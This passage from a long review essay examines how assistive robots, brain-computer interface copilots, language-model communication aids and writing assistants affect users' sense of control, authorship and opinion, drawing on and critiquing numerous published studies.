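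Correct pushes didn't make people any faster, so this was another task in which help could do little to improve performance. Wrong pushes did little damage, as people failed to reach the correct target in only 2.7% of trials across the experiment. Ratings were still significantly lower with wrong pushes than with none. Evidently, a machine can reduce users' sense of control by pushing the wrong way, even when they overcome the push and reach their target.

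Aronson and Short made misdirected help much harder to overcome. They put a robot arm in a public walkway and invited passers-by to pick up one of two cups of sweets. The software assumed people were aiming for one of three points around the cups, none of which was above a cup, so its help always drew the arm away from the cup they wanted. With control split evenly, the 30 participants succeeded in 35% of their first attempts.

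For the 16 people who had succeeded at most once in four attempts, Aronson and Short then raised the user's share of control to 80% and halved the arm's speed. These participants succeeded in 61 of their next 64 attempts, which shows that people who had mostly failed when the system guessed wrong could succeed when they had more control and more time. Because the arm's speed changed too, the improvement can't be attributed to the extra control alone. Nobody tried the arm without the misdirected help.

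People also learned to manage the bad help, succeeding slightly more often in the later attempts at each level of difficulty. Some looked for a position where the arm would stay still above the cup, then started the descent and made only small corrections. Others first moved the joystick around to learn how the arm responded.

This ability to adapt helps the user but makes the user's goal harder for the software to infer. Aronson and Short point out that systems usually infer goals as if people pushed the joystick the way they would without help. Someone who pushes left to cancel a pull to the right may not want anything on the left, and someone who is testing the joystick doesn't yet want to go anywhere. If the system treats these movements as evidence of a goal, it may give more weight to the wrong one. The user may then have to push harder, and the system will misinterpret that too.

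Good assistance also changes what people do. In the bubble game, when players and software shared control equally, ten of the 24 players described steering only in a general direction and letting the system handle the details. One "stopped caring about accuracy" because the system took care of it. Choosing where to go and leaving the movements to the system is a reasonable way to share the work, provided the system follows the player's choice. But it makes players' commands less precise, so the software has less information for telling apart two goals that are close together.

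### Control over a household robot

A robot that cleans or cooks while its owner is out raises the question of who decides what it does. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 21 people about four possible household robots. Participants watched a short video of a real robot, read a description of each version and rated how much agency they would have over it on a five-point scale. The ratings below are estimates from a statistical model of their answers, for people who didn't mention trusting an outside operator.

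| Robot | Estimated agency rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The user operates it remotely | 3.4 |
| It learns from the user's demonstrations, then acts alone | 2.5 |
| It acts alone, as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| A hired professional operates it remotely | 1.4 |

Involving a third party lowered the ratings more than autonomy did. Yang and colleagues counted the manufacturer as a third party, so the difference between the two autonomous robots depends partly on who taught them. They conclude that a robot programmed by its user largely preserves the sense of agency, which is generous because its rating of 2.5 is below the middle of the scale. In the description, the user could also take over this robot with a controller at any time. The description of the manufacturer's version included no such option, so some of the difference in ratings may come from the controller.

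The participants had little everyday experience with robots and were judging ones they had never used. None of the four versions blended the user's movements with its own. The survey is therefore better evidence about what people expect than about how shared control feels.

Their preferences changed with the risk of the task. For watering plants and fetching the mail, people mostly favoured a robot that acts alone. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or bringing medicine to someone recovering from surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to operate the robot themselves, and they ranked the manufacturer's autonomous robot last. If people who use a robot arm every day share these preferences, software that sets alpha by its confidence should also leave the user more control when a mistake would be dangerous, even if its confidence about what the user wants is as high as in a safer task.

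## Brain-computer interfaces and communication aids

Most people in the experiments so far could do the task by hand, so an assistant that took over part of it took away some control they already had. Someone who steers a cursor with brain signals may have very little control to begin with. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a faint, noisy signal, which *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* identifies as the critical limit on how well such devices work. Implanted electrodes give a clearer signal but require neurosurgery.

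Suppose a decoder, the program that interprets the signal, correctly identifies whether a person wants to go left or right 60% of the time, which is about the average in two of the experiments below. The cursor then goes left 60% of the time when the person wants left, and 40% of the time when they want right. The difference, 0.20, is a third of the unaided mouse user's in the earlier example of targets A and B. An assistant could add a great deal to this person's control and can't take much away. But people whose own signal has so little effect may find it hard to tell whether a success was theirs or the machine's.

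### Feeling in control of a decoded movement

In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) had people move a cursor left or right by imagining clasping their left or right hand. An arrow showed which way to move it. After each trial, people answered yes or no to whether they had felt they were controlling the cursor.

In the first experiment, with eight people, the decoder read the correct direction about 77% of the time. When the cursor followed the decoder without added delay, people felt in control on 84% of trials. A delay of 3.75 seconds reduced this to 58%. When the experimenters reversed the cursor, so that imagining the left hand sent it right, people felt in control on between 20% and 34% of trials. A second experiment found no measurable effect from delays of up to a second, although delays of a few tenths of a second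 can weaken the sense of control over ordinary movements.

The reversed cursor sometimes went the right way because the decoder had misread the brain and the reversal cancelled the mistake. People tended to feel in control on those trials too. In every condition, whether they said they felt in control depended on how much of the time the cursor moved toward the side they were aiming for. They became more likely than not to say so when it did this between 62% and 68% of the time. After Evans and colleagues accounted for this, decoder accuracy explained only 0.07% of the remaining variation in the answers. In a further condition, the cursor moved at random, whatever people imagined. They still felt in control on 39% of trials on average, though this varied widely between people.

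These people felt in control when they were not, as users might if an assistant moved the cursor to the right target regardless of their brain signal.

Other researchers have given people false successes on purpose. In one experiment that *Mine Works Better* describes, people controlled a robot's movements with a genuine success rate of 80% and rated their agency at 3.1 out of 7. When false successes raised the apparent rate to 90%, the rating rose to 4.6. In another experiment, flattering feedback also affected people's actual control. Those who had been doing badly improved, but those who had been doing well got worse, perhaps because they could no longer tell from the feedback which attempts had worked.

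In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) had people control a robotic hand through a decoder that classified their brain activity. The 27 people analysed in the first study imagined moving their right hand to make the robotic hand press a key. After each press, they rated from 0 to 10 how far the hand had moved according to their own will. People whose decoders had been more accurate during training reported more control, even though nobody had told them the accuracy. The correlation was 0.44 in the first study and 0.30 in a second study with 30 new people.

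This seems to contradict Evans and colleagues, who found that the decoder's accuracy hardly mattered. The results probably differ because Evans and colleagues often broke the link between what the decoder read and what people saw. With the robotic hand, a better decoder made the hand move more often when people wanted it to. In both experiments, people could have judged their control simply by comparing what they saw with what they had intended.

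Caspar and colleagues also measured intentional binding by asking people to estimate the delay between a key press and the tone that followed, both with the robotic hand and with their own finger. The average estimates were about the same, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by about five to one. The researchers concluded that people can have an immediate feeling of agency without any sensation from their muscles.

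The averages don't show that the difference between the finger and the robotic hand depended on the delay. At the shortest delay, people estimated 210 ms with their own finger and 290 ms with the robotic hand. At the longest, they estimated 624 ms with their finger and 541 ms with the robotic hand. Estimates with the robotic hand were thus closer to the middle of the range, as they might be if people were judging less carefully. People always used the robotic hand second, and they rated their mental fatigue afterwards at 6.1 out of 10, compared with 3.1 after using their own finger. The study had no condition in which the hand moved without the person willing it, so, as Caspar and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show that either kind of press produced a strong sense of agency. In the second study, people gave shorter estimates on trials where they felt more in control, but the correlation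 was only −0.11.

### When the hand does the opposite

A person with an implant has more control to lose and may notice losing it more easily. Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, worked with a man who had lost the use of his hands after a spinal cord injury. He had 96 electrodes implanted in the hand area of his motor cortex and had two years of practice. The system decoded which of four hand movements he was attempting and stimulated his forearm muscles to carry it out.

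On half of the trials, the experimenters made the system do the opposite of what they had asked the participant to do, such as closing his hand instead of opening it. A screen showing a virtual hand covered his own, so they could also show him one movement while his muscles made another. He then said whether he had felt in control.

| Movement he saw | Movement he felt | Trials on which he felt in control |
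|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 69% |
| Right | Wrong | 52% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8% |

When both sources of feedback showed the wrong movement, he almost never felt that it was his. When they conflicted, the sensation of movement influenced him somewhat more than vision did. Vision may have dominated for Evans and colleagues' participants only because they had no sensation of movement to compare it with. Users may therefore be more likely to mistake a device's actions for their own if it is a robot arm they can only see than if it moves their muscles.

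The wrong movements also affected the decoder, which matters more for intent inference. After the muscles moved, activity in the man's motor cortex resembled the actual movement more than the intended one. When his hand did the opposite of what he intended, the decoder's evidence for the intended movement fell and its evidence for the opposite movement rose. Seeing the wrong movement without feeling it had no significant effect.

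This did no harm in the experiment because the system had already selected its action. But an assistant that kept reading the brain during a movement could misinterpret the brain's response to its own error as evidence of what the user wanted. Software can misread a joystick in a similar way, when a user pushes left only to cancel an unwanted pull to the right. The joystick user is at least doing something different, whereas a user may have no way to suppress the brain's response to feeling the machine's error.

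Serino and colleagues found that the decoder was more accurate on trials where the man felt in control. In one of the two conditions with conflicting feedback, this held even though the feedback was the same on every trial. They suggest that the sense of agency improves the device's performance, but a clearer brain signal might equally have produced both the better decoding and the feeling of control.

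All of this evidence comes from one exceptionally practised man. He could also tell, without seeing his arm, which movements the stimulator produced, so he may have learned to recognise its patterns in a way that newer users couldn't.

A later analysis of his data, *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025), suggests that his answers did not depend only on the feedback. In trials with conflicting feedback, whether he felt in control was related to the timing of a rhythm of about eight cycles per second in his motor cortex during the half second before the movement. In a separate experiment, he watched a clock and reported when his hand had moved. Relative to the actual movements, his reported times were about 114 ms earlier when he had triggered the movement than when the stimulator had imposed it.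 That comparison includes the unwilled movements that Caspar and colleagues' study lacked, though again for only one person.

### AI copilots

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, added intent inference to a device that reads signals from the scalp. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), the university's account of the work, four people tested it. Three had no motor impairment, and the fourth was a man paralysed from the waist down, who controlled the device by attempting to move his legs. It works roughly as follows:

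1. A cap records EEG signals from the scalp while the person attempts or makes a movement.
2. A neural network picks out the relevant patterns, and a Kalman filter, which estimates a changing quantity from noisy readings, converts them into a direction and speed.
3. A copilot uses this movement to infer the target. The cursor copilot is a second neural network, which learned by trial and error and keeps a memory of earlier steps. For the robot arm, a camera and an image-recognition model locate the blocks and the crosses where they might go.
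4. The copilot helps guide the cursor or arm. When the arm comes within 2.54 cm of a block or an available cross, it picks up or puts down the block by itself.

EEG also picks up eye movements, so a decoder could learn to follow where people look instead of what they try to do. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues trained their decoder with prompts such as "Left Leg" that appeared at random positions on the screen, so that relying on eye movements would usually give the wrong answer.

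In the cursor task, people had to move the cursor to one of eight targets and hold it there for half a second. With the copilot, the paralysed man hit targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate, and the other three averaged 2.1 times theirs, according to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*. The robot arm task was harder. In its simpler version, people had to pick up one block and put it on one cross.

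| Participant | Successes without the copilot | Successes with the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Man with paralysis | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First unimpaired participant | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second unimpaired participant | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third unimpaired participant | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

In the longer version, people had to move four blocks to four crosses in a prescribed order. The paralysed man took about six and a half minutes with the copilot and couldn't complete the task without it. The review gives his success rate with help as 93%. This can't be a share of sequences, because he did only seven, so it probably means that 26 of the 28 blocks ended up in the right place.

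That seems odd given that he succeeded in 10 of 32 single-block trials. The difference probably arose because those trials ended as soon as he put the block down anywhere, whereas in the longer task he could pick up a misplaced block and try again. If so, much of his control over the outcome came from being able to undo both his own mistakes and the copilot's.

The block task is also fairly good evidence that his brain signal influenced the result. A robot that put each of the four blocks on a different cross at random would get one in four right on average. If the copilot had no access to the instructions, the information about which block went where had to come from him. If it had had access to them, the robot could have placed the blocks just as well without any control from him.

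The copilot still needs a usable signal from the user. Two other people with paralysed legs tried the system for a day, but Lee and colleagues did not continue with them because the decoder couldn't read their attempted movements well enough. The researchers stress that other mental tasks might have worked better for these two. The man who continued could presumably use his hands, so he would not depend on such an arm.

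Neither the study's supplement, which sets out its tasks and measures, nor the university's account mentions a measure of how much control users felt or a planned test of wrong guesses. Some errors happened anyway, including one in an early sequence when the arm picked up the wrong block for the paralysed man. Evans and colleagues' results suggest that users would feel in control whenever the copilot moved toward the target they wanted, and Serino and colleagues' results suggest that a clearly wrong movement would feel foreign. Neither experiment shows what people feel when a noisy signal leaves them unsure whether they or the copilot made the error. As with the pointer, researchers could make the copilot occasionally choose the wrong target and collect ratings of control, but here they would also need to ask users whether they thought each mistake was their own or the copilot's.

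### A kitchen robot with three levels of help

The Tokyo company Araya did ask participants about agency in its study *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026). Thirty healthy adults worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen, each with a robot. Each pair had ten minutes to serve both people their assigned food and drink. The system combined EEG with an eye tracker. When people chose an action by imagining a movement, they could clench their jaw to cancel it if the system had misread them.

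| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving the robot | Person steers by gaze | Person looks at a destination, robot drives there | Robot |
| Choosing the item | Gaze | Gaze | EEG |
| Choosing to pick up or put down | EEG | EEG | Robot |
| Pairs that succeeded | 2 of 15 (13.3%) | 12 of 15 (80.0%) | 10 of 15 (66.7%) |
| Average time | 483 seconds | 425 seconds | 151 seconds |

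Both of the more automated versions were significantly more successful than assisted teleoperation, but not significantly different from each other. In the "full automation" version, people still chose between two meals and two drinks, so the name is slightly misleading. They chose using EEG alone, which identified the imagined movement correctly only 59% of the time in offline tests. No pair ran out of time in this version, so all five failures must have involved the wrong food or drink. With assisted teleoperation, ten of the 13 failures were timeouts.

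If each of a pair's four choices had been correct 59% of the time, only about 12% of pairs would have succeeded with full automation. The choices must have been more reliable during the task, perhaps because the system waited for three matching readings in a row before it acted. Even so, the fully automated version left people only the decision about what to serve, and it read that decision from the least reliable input. The shared version used gaze for the same decision. As *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* acknowledges, the study therefore compares ways of reading people's choices as much as levels of automation.

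People answered the Sense of Agency Scale after each version. Positive agency, the sense of being in charge, differed across the three versions overall (p = 0.046), but no two versions differed significantly. The comparison closest to significance was between shared autonomy and full automation, with positive agency higher under shared autonomy (p = 0.065). Negative agency, the sense of being helpless, did not differ significantly (p = 0.60). The statistics correspond to 28 respondents, not 30.

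The paper's abstract concludes that shared autonomy preserved users' agency, but these tests can't support that conclusion because they don't show that agency was equal across the versions. The scale's questions are general, so it was unlikely to detect small differences in agency between three ways of ordering pasta.

People found full automation easiest and generally preferred it for routine tasks, but they wanted more feedback and the ability to intervene. According to the paper, people with severe impairments might care more about keeping control than these healthy volunteers did. That is possible, but when Gopinath and colleagues let people choose how much a robot arm helped them, it was the participants with spinal cord injuries who asked for more help the second time.

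### From brain signals to sentences

A mistake is easy to recognise when a machine brings someone the wrong drink, but harder to recognise when it produces the wrong words, because they can look exactly like something the person might have said.

While a person tries to speak, speech implants record from areas of the brain that control movement. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes a system by Willett and colleagues in which a neural network reads 192 channels of brain activity in steps of 50 ms and estimates how likely each speech sound is. A language model, which has learned what words tend to follow others, then helps turn the sounds into sentences. The system produced 62 words a minute, compared with 10 to 15 for most communication aids, but got 23.8% of the words wrong.

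A common way of combining the two sources is to give each candidate sentence a score:

$$\text{score}(w) = \log P(x \mid w) + \lambda \log P(w)$$

Here x is the recorded brain activity and w is a candidate sentence. The first term measures how well the sentence explains the brain activity, and the second is the probability the language model assigns to the sentence without using the brain activity. The designers choose λ, the weight of the language model. At λ = 1 this is Bayes' rule, with the language model as the prior.

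Suppose someone tries to say "I want my goat". The brain activity favours "goat" over "coat" by four to one, but the language model assigns "coat" 50 times the probability of "goat" after "I want my". At λ = 1, this strong prior outweighs the weak evidence, and the system favours "coat" by 12.5 to one. At λ = 0.3, it would narrowly choose "goat". But far more people want their coats, and the same setting would also print "goat" for any of them whose noisy signal favoured it by four to one.

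Repeating the sentence may not help if a speech system treats each sentence separately, because the second attempt to say "goat" then starts from the same odds as the first. When a person steers a pointer, each further push adds to the evidence. If the speech system combined three equally strong, independent attempts, the evidence would favour "goat" by 64 to one, enough to outweigh the language model.

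To determine when the brain signal should override the language model, the system also needs an accurate estimate of how reliable its reading of the signal is. *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* reports that the confidence scores of current systems do not reliably separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. If a system gives odds of four to one in favour of "goat", the true odds might be twenty to one, or the figure might be uninformative.

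A better language model should reduce the total number of errors, which gives more control to someone who can't otherwise speak, but the errors that remain are harder for listeners to notice. A system with a weak language model might print "I want my gote", and a listener would ask what that meant. If a better model wrongly prints "I want my coat", the listener has no reason to ask and fetches the coat. Unless the user notices and objects, everyone else believes that this is what the user said. The user did speak, and can have a strong sense of having spoken, even though the language model wrote the sentence that others attribute to them.

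### Communication aids

People who can't speak but can move their eyes or a finger often use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) aids, such as eye-tracking keyboards and devices that read typed text aloud. Their input is more reliable than EEG but very slow. Jean-Dominique Bauby, who was almost completely paralysed, wrote *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* by blinking one eyelid. He probably chose his words more deliberately than most authors do, but blinking is too slow for ordinary conversation.

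Language models can save much of the typing. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) describes a scheme in which users type only the first letter of each word. The letters "iwmc" could stand for "I want my coat", "I will make coffee" or many other sentences, so the software has to predict which ones are plausible. If the suggestions don't include the sentence the user had in mind, the user must type more or settle for another.

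*Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023) tested a system of this kind called SpeakFaster, which also uses the context of the conversation. In simulations, it saved 57% more motor actions than ordinary predictive keyboards. Nineteen people who didn't use communication aids made similar savings when typing by hand on a mobile device, but their overall typing speed changed relatively little. Two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles, typed with their eyes and were 29% to 60% faster than with their usual kind of keyboard. The difference is probably because reading suggestions takes time, which is only worthwhile when each keystroke is slow.

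For someone who types 12 words a minute, a gain of that size would cut the time for a 12-word reply from a minute to between 38 and 47 seconds. The reply may then arrive before the conversation has moved on. Control over what one says includes control over when one says it, and a rough answer given in time may express more than a perfectly worded one that comes too late. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* reports that people with locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious but almost unable to move, describe profound distress before they can communicate and a meaningful quality of life afterward.

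*Aging Up AAC* (2024), which reviews earlier research, describes AAC users as "enthusiastic but cautious" about language models. Users can find it hard to get a model to produce exactly what they want to say, and they worry about models "undermining autonomy".

This help is valuable to slow typists because it saves them time, but that also makes it harder to refuse. Someone who types quickly can reject a suggestion that is nearly right and write their own sentence in a few seconds, while for the person typing 12 words a minute this takes most of a minute, with someone waiting. They may well accept a sentence that is more polite, more cheerful or blander than what they meant. An accepted suggestion is therefore weaker evidence of what a slow typist wanted to say. If the software learns from what its users accept, it may register that tone as their preference and suggest it more often.

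The problem is greater for people whose lives or ways of speaking differ from those in the model's training text. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* notes that what AAC users want to write can differ from typical training data. Researchers have tried to correct for this, for example by using crowdsourced AAC messages to select more suitable training text from social media, but other people invented those messages by imagining what an AAC user would say.

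Some systems also use what the other person in the conversation says to improve predictions, as *Aging Up AAC* describes. This should help with most replies. If a carer asks "Do you want your coat?", the software can offer "Yes, please" and "No, thank you". But someone who wants to say that the coat isn't theirs, or to change the subject, has to spell the reply letter by letter. Because the answers the carer expects are quicker to give, the person asking the questions gains some influence over the replies.

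A chatbot that drafts whole replies takes over even more of the writing. Suppose a person with an implant uses a cursor to select one of three drafts. The implant may read the choice perfectly, and the person may feel in full control of the cursor, but the choice conveys at most about 1.6 bits of information, less than one freely chosen letter (up to 4.7 bits). Nearly everything else in the reply comes from the chatbot and the conversation so far. That might be all the person wants for a message about delivery times. For a message to a friend, they could give the chatbot a few words of their own, which would take more effort but give them more control over the reply.

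## Writing assistants: whose text, and whose opinion

Most users of writing assistants can type a whole reply themselves, so they have more control to give up than someone who types with their eyes. A job applicant, for example, might ask a chatbot for a cover letter, change a few words and send it. The applicant's psychological ownership, declared authorship and actual control over the content need not match. They might feel little attachment to the letter but sign it without hesitation, having decided almost nothing in it except the employer's name.

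Writing assistants can offer inline suggestions based on the text so far while a person types, or produce text on request after the person has said what they want. Strictly speaking, only inline suggestions involve inferring intent, although a chatbot given a three-word request also has to guess almost everything. Much of the evidence on ownership comes from text on request, while the evidence on changes of opinion comes from inline suggestions, so findings about one may not hold for the other.

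### Signing a text one did not write

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner et al., 2023), 30 people each produced four postcards from New York and uploaded them to a website that looked like a blog. They wrote one card themselves. For the other three, they edited up to 30 words of an AI draft, chose one of three AI-written cards, and received a finished card they couldn't change. They then marked, on a line from "me" to "AI", who each text should belong to. They mostly placed the AI-written cards toward the AI end, and being able to edit or choose made no significant difference. Yet when filling in a blank author field, most entered their own name, and only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI for each kind of AI-written card.

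Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect, but its size seems to depend heavily on whether the form for crediting authors lists the AI as an option. In their second study, 96 people received two finished postcards, supposedly written by an AI and a human ghostwriter, and picked each card's author from a list. The list included the AI, and 71 people credited it. Someone facing a blank field may not think of software as a possible author. Even with the list, people's views about whom the card should belong to were only weakly related to whether they credited the AI (a correlation of 0.24).

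Slightly more people, 79, credited Sasha. Draxler and colleagues treat this difference as highly significant, with a test value of 31.92, but the test they name can't give more than 8 when the two totals differ by eight people. People may well credit a human ghostwriter more readily than a machine, but these numbers are weak evidence for it.

Participants may also have signed the postcards just to show who was sending greetings, as people sign printed birthday cards without claiming to have written the verse. The ownership question, "to whom should this text belong?", is also problematic because it concerns entitlement as much as feeling. Some participants defended leaving the AI out, one arguing that it is "really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say". But the experimenters had generated the cards before anyone clicked the button, and nobody had told the AI what they wanted to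 say, so that description doesn't fit this study, though it may fit other uses.

Participants felt more in control when they could edit a card, but choosing one of three cards gave them no measurably greater sense of control than receiving a single one. Some communication aids let users choose among three drafted replies, and those users might likewise feel that the choice gives them little control over the message.

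### What makes a text feel like one's own

How much a person writes makes a large difference to their sense of ownership. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) asked people either to write a story of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns or to write a prompt of a set length for GPT-3.5 to produce one. Participants then rated their ownership, responsibility and connection to the story on seven-point scales, and Joshi and Vogel averaged the ratings.

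| What the person wrote | Ownership, first experiment (31 people) | Ownership, second experiment (34 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 3 words | 1.80 | not tested |
| Prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | not tested |
| Prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 4.69 |
| Prompt of 175–200 words | not tested | 4.70 |
| Prompt of 200–250 words | not tested | 4.54 |
| The whole story | 6.29 | 6.19 |

Up to about 150 words, longer prompts contained more of the plot, and the stories resembled them more closely. So people's greater sense of ownership matched a real increase in their influence. Beyond that length, extra words had no measurable effect. Even people who had written more words than the finished story contained rated their ownership about a point and a half lower than when they wrote the story themselves, perhaps because the model always rewrote what they had given it.

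Few people write such long prompts by choice. In a third experiment, with 156 people, prompts averaged 35 words with an ordinary interface. Joshi and Vogel then made people hold down the submit button for up to 20 seconds if their prompt was short, and the average rose to 77 words. A delay of up to 60 seconds worked no better. In later experiments, similar techniques increased both prompt length and felt ownership. When the software also suggested ways to expand the prompt, people submitted even longer prompts but felt no more ownership, which suggests that the extra words need to come from the writer.

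Joshi and Vogel describe an experiment by Lehmann and colleagues, published in 2022, in which people felt more ownership when they accepted suggestions by hand than when the software inserted them automatically. Accepting by hand also gives writers more actual control, provided they sometimes reject suggestions.

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, built an editor that followed this advice. It suggested one sentence at a time, in grey, only when the writer clicked a button, and added it to the draft only if the writer accepted it. Each of 176 people wrote an email without AI, a project proposal with generic suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", presented as a writing coach. On a seven-point scale, ownership ratings were 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Mental workload also fell by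 about 0.9 points. The AI supplied roughly 30% of the words in both assisted texts.

Each kind of help came with a different kind of document, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the help from the effect of the document. People might feel less attached to a proposal for a made-up project than to an email even if they wrote both alone. The experiment also can't show whether Emma, the coach, made any difference, since only the cover letter had a coach.

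Half the participants gave the software a sample of their writing, and it matched its suggestions to their style. These participants rated their ownership of the text 0.43 points higher than the others did, although about five percentage points more of their text came from the AI. Without style matching, the software used stock phrases such as "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset", which few people would recognise as their own voice.

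The matching may not explain the whole effect, because only that half had submitted a writing sample. Submitting one takes a little effort, and people may then expect the software's suggestions to sound like them. Draxler and colleagues separated the effect of matching from the effect of submitting a sample by collecting samples from everyone and using only half of them. They detected no effect of real personalisation on ownership, though with 30 people they could easily have missed one of this size. Whatever the cause, felt ownership was higher when the writer's share of the words was lower. An assistant that imitates its user well could therefore write more and more of the text while the user increasingly feels that the text is their own.

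An assistant's effect on users' sense of authorship depends on the kind of help it gives. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of people writing about gratitude, those who accepted more suggestions from a co-writing assistant felt less ownership and less control. Participants found the co-writing assistant easier to use than one that only offered guidance, but attributed more of the text to themselves when they had guidance. Spann and Hess also found, in a creative task with 400 people, that participants felt more ownership when an AI supported their work than when it automated it.

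### Planning, drafting and revising

In *From Planning to Revision*, Gero, Long and colleagues (2026) had 253 people write a short essay with AI help before, during or after drafting, or with no help. Help at any stage reduced people's sense of ownership, but help with planning reduced it only slightly. The largest loss, 1.65 points, came when the AI turned people's own outlines into a draft. These people credited the AI with 57% of the text and 27% of the ideas. Their essays also scored the highest, at 7.27 out of 9, compared with 5.69 for people who had no help.

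An outline leaves a great deal undecided, which may explain why people credited the AI with a quarter of the ideas even though the outline was theirs. Someone who notes "cost" as an argument against school uniforms has not said who pays, whether the sum is large, or why it should outweigh the benefits. Whoever writes the paragraph has to settle these points, and many writers discover what they think about them only while writing.

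The small effect of planning help is harder to interpret, because planning largely determines what an essay says. A person could take the whole argument from an AI and still feel that the essay was theirs because they wrote every sentence. That probably didn't happen here, since people took fewer ideas from the planning help than from the AI's drafts. People also don't judge ownership by wording alone. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) cites earlier research in which AI help with generating ideas reduced people's sense of ownership.

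Who writes first may affect people's sense of authorship more than how much each side contributes. In *PeerPen* (2026), people used an assistant to reply to others who had asked for mental health support online. One participant described the work as roughly half theirs and half the AI's, and felt most ownership when they wrote a response first and then had the AI strengthen it. Two others felt that they were just tidying up the AI's text, and one of them would have preferred the AI to tidy up theirs. These are only a few people's impressions, but a plausible explanation is that people who start from a fluent AI draft have no version of their own to compare it with, so they have to work out what they would have said while reading it.

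### Responsibility and the next task

Psychological ownership matters partly because it seems to affect how responsible people feel for a text. In *Delegated Minds*, Rose, Coors and Weinmann (2026) had 138 people complete a writing task by hand or with a GPT-based assistant. Those with the assistant felt less in control, felt they had put less of themselves into the text, and knew it less well. They also reported less ownership and less responsibility. In the statistical analysis, the loss of ownership accounted for the whole loss of responsibility.

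The experiment controlled whether people used an assistant, but not how much ownership they felt, so it can't prove that feeling ownership makes people feel responsible. People may have answered the questions about ownership and responsibility in similar ways because the questions are similar. An employer who finds a false claim in a cover letter will still blame the applicant, even if the applicant feels less responsible for it. If assistance weakens the feeling of responsibility, writers may check less carefully when they have more unfamiliar text to check.

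Ownership also seems related to what people do later. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), people either wrote personal goals or received goals an AI had written for them. The AI's goals scored higher on standard criteria for good goals, but people felt less ownership of them and were less likely to have acted on them two weeks later. Ownership accounted for 32% of the difference in action. As with responsibility, this share comes from a statistical model, and something else about writing one's own goals, such as remembering them better, could have raised both ownership and action.

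Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes another experiment, in which about 270 professionals did a writing task typical of their jobs and then a second piece of writing. For the first task, some wrote by hand, some copied and pasted an AI's answer, and some worked with the AI on their own ideas. Compared with writing by hand, copying reduced ownership by nearly 20%, and confidence and the sense that the work was meaningful by nearly 10%. Working with the AI made no meaningful difference to any of the three. According to *Write the bad first draft yourself*, a training guide that discusses the experiment, the group that worked with the AI wrote a draft first and then used AI to refine it.

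Everyone then did another task without AI. People who had copied earlier still had less confidence in their ability and found the work less meaningful. Right after copying, they had enjoyed the task and liked the result up to 29% more than people who wrote by hand. But after the unaided task, they were 21% less satisfied with the result than people who had written by hand both times.

This last drop could be a contrast effect, because one's own text looks worse after a polished one. The experimenters also told participants to copy, which may have felt more degrading than choosing to. The experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes, so it can't show whether the loss of confidence lasts until the next day. But it does suggest why users might not notice the loss soon enough, since copying felt best while participants were doing it.

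### Completing someone else's sentence

Inline suggestions are shorter than drafts and easier to ignore, but they reach the writer earlier, often before the thought is complete. They come from a language model, and some systems also use the writer's own habits. Draxler and colleagues mention Gmail's Smart Compose, which mixes a general model with one trained on the user's sent messages. In its simplest form, such a mixture is

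$$P(w) = \lambda\,P_{\text{own}}(w) + (1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{all}}(w)$$

where w is a possible continuation, P_own comes from the user's past writing, P_all from everyone's, and λ is the weight on the user's own habits. Suppose someone types "I think the new policy is". Among writers in general, 70% would continue with "a good idea" and 30% with "a mistake". This person is a sceptic, and their own history suggests 20% and 80%. With λ at 0.25, the mixture gives "a good idea" a probability of 0.575, so the software suggests the opposite of what the person probably thinks. It would suggest "a mistake" only if λ were above 0.4.

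The sceptic has complete control over the words and can overrule this suggestion just by continuing to type, which is far easier than overruling a wrong pull from a robot arm. But they will probably have read the suggestion first, and may now be thinking about what is good about the policy. According to research reviewed by Draxler and colleagues, people treat suggested words as predictions of what they were going to write, but treat suggested phrases more as ideas. The timing of the suggestion may also encourage people to think the idea was their own, as Wegner's account of the feeling of control predicts.

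### Biased autocomplete and the writer's opinion

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early test of whether an AI assistant's suggestions change writers' opinions. Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured social media, and others had one that opposed it. People with an assistant took its side twice as often as people who wrote without AI help, and were more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

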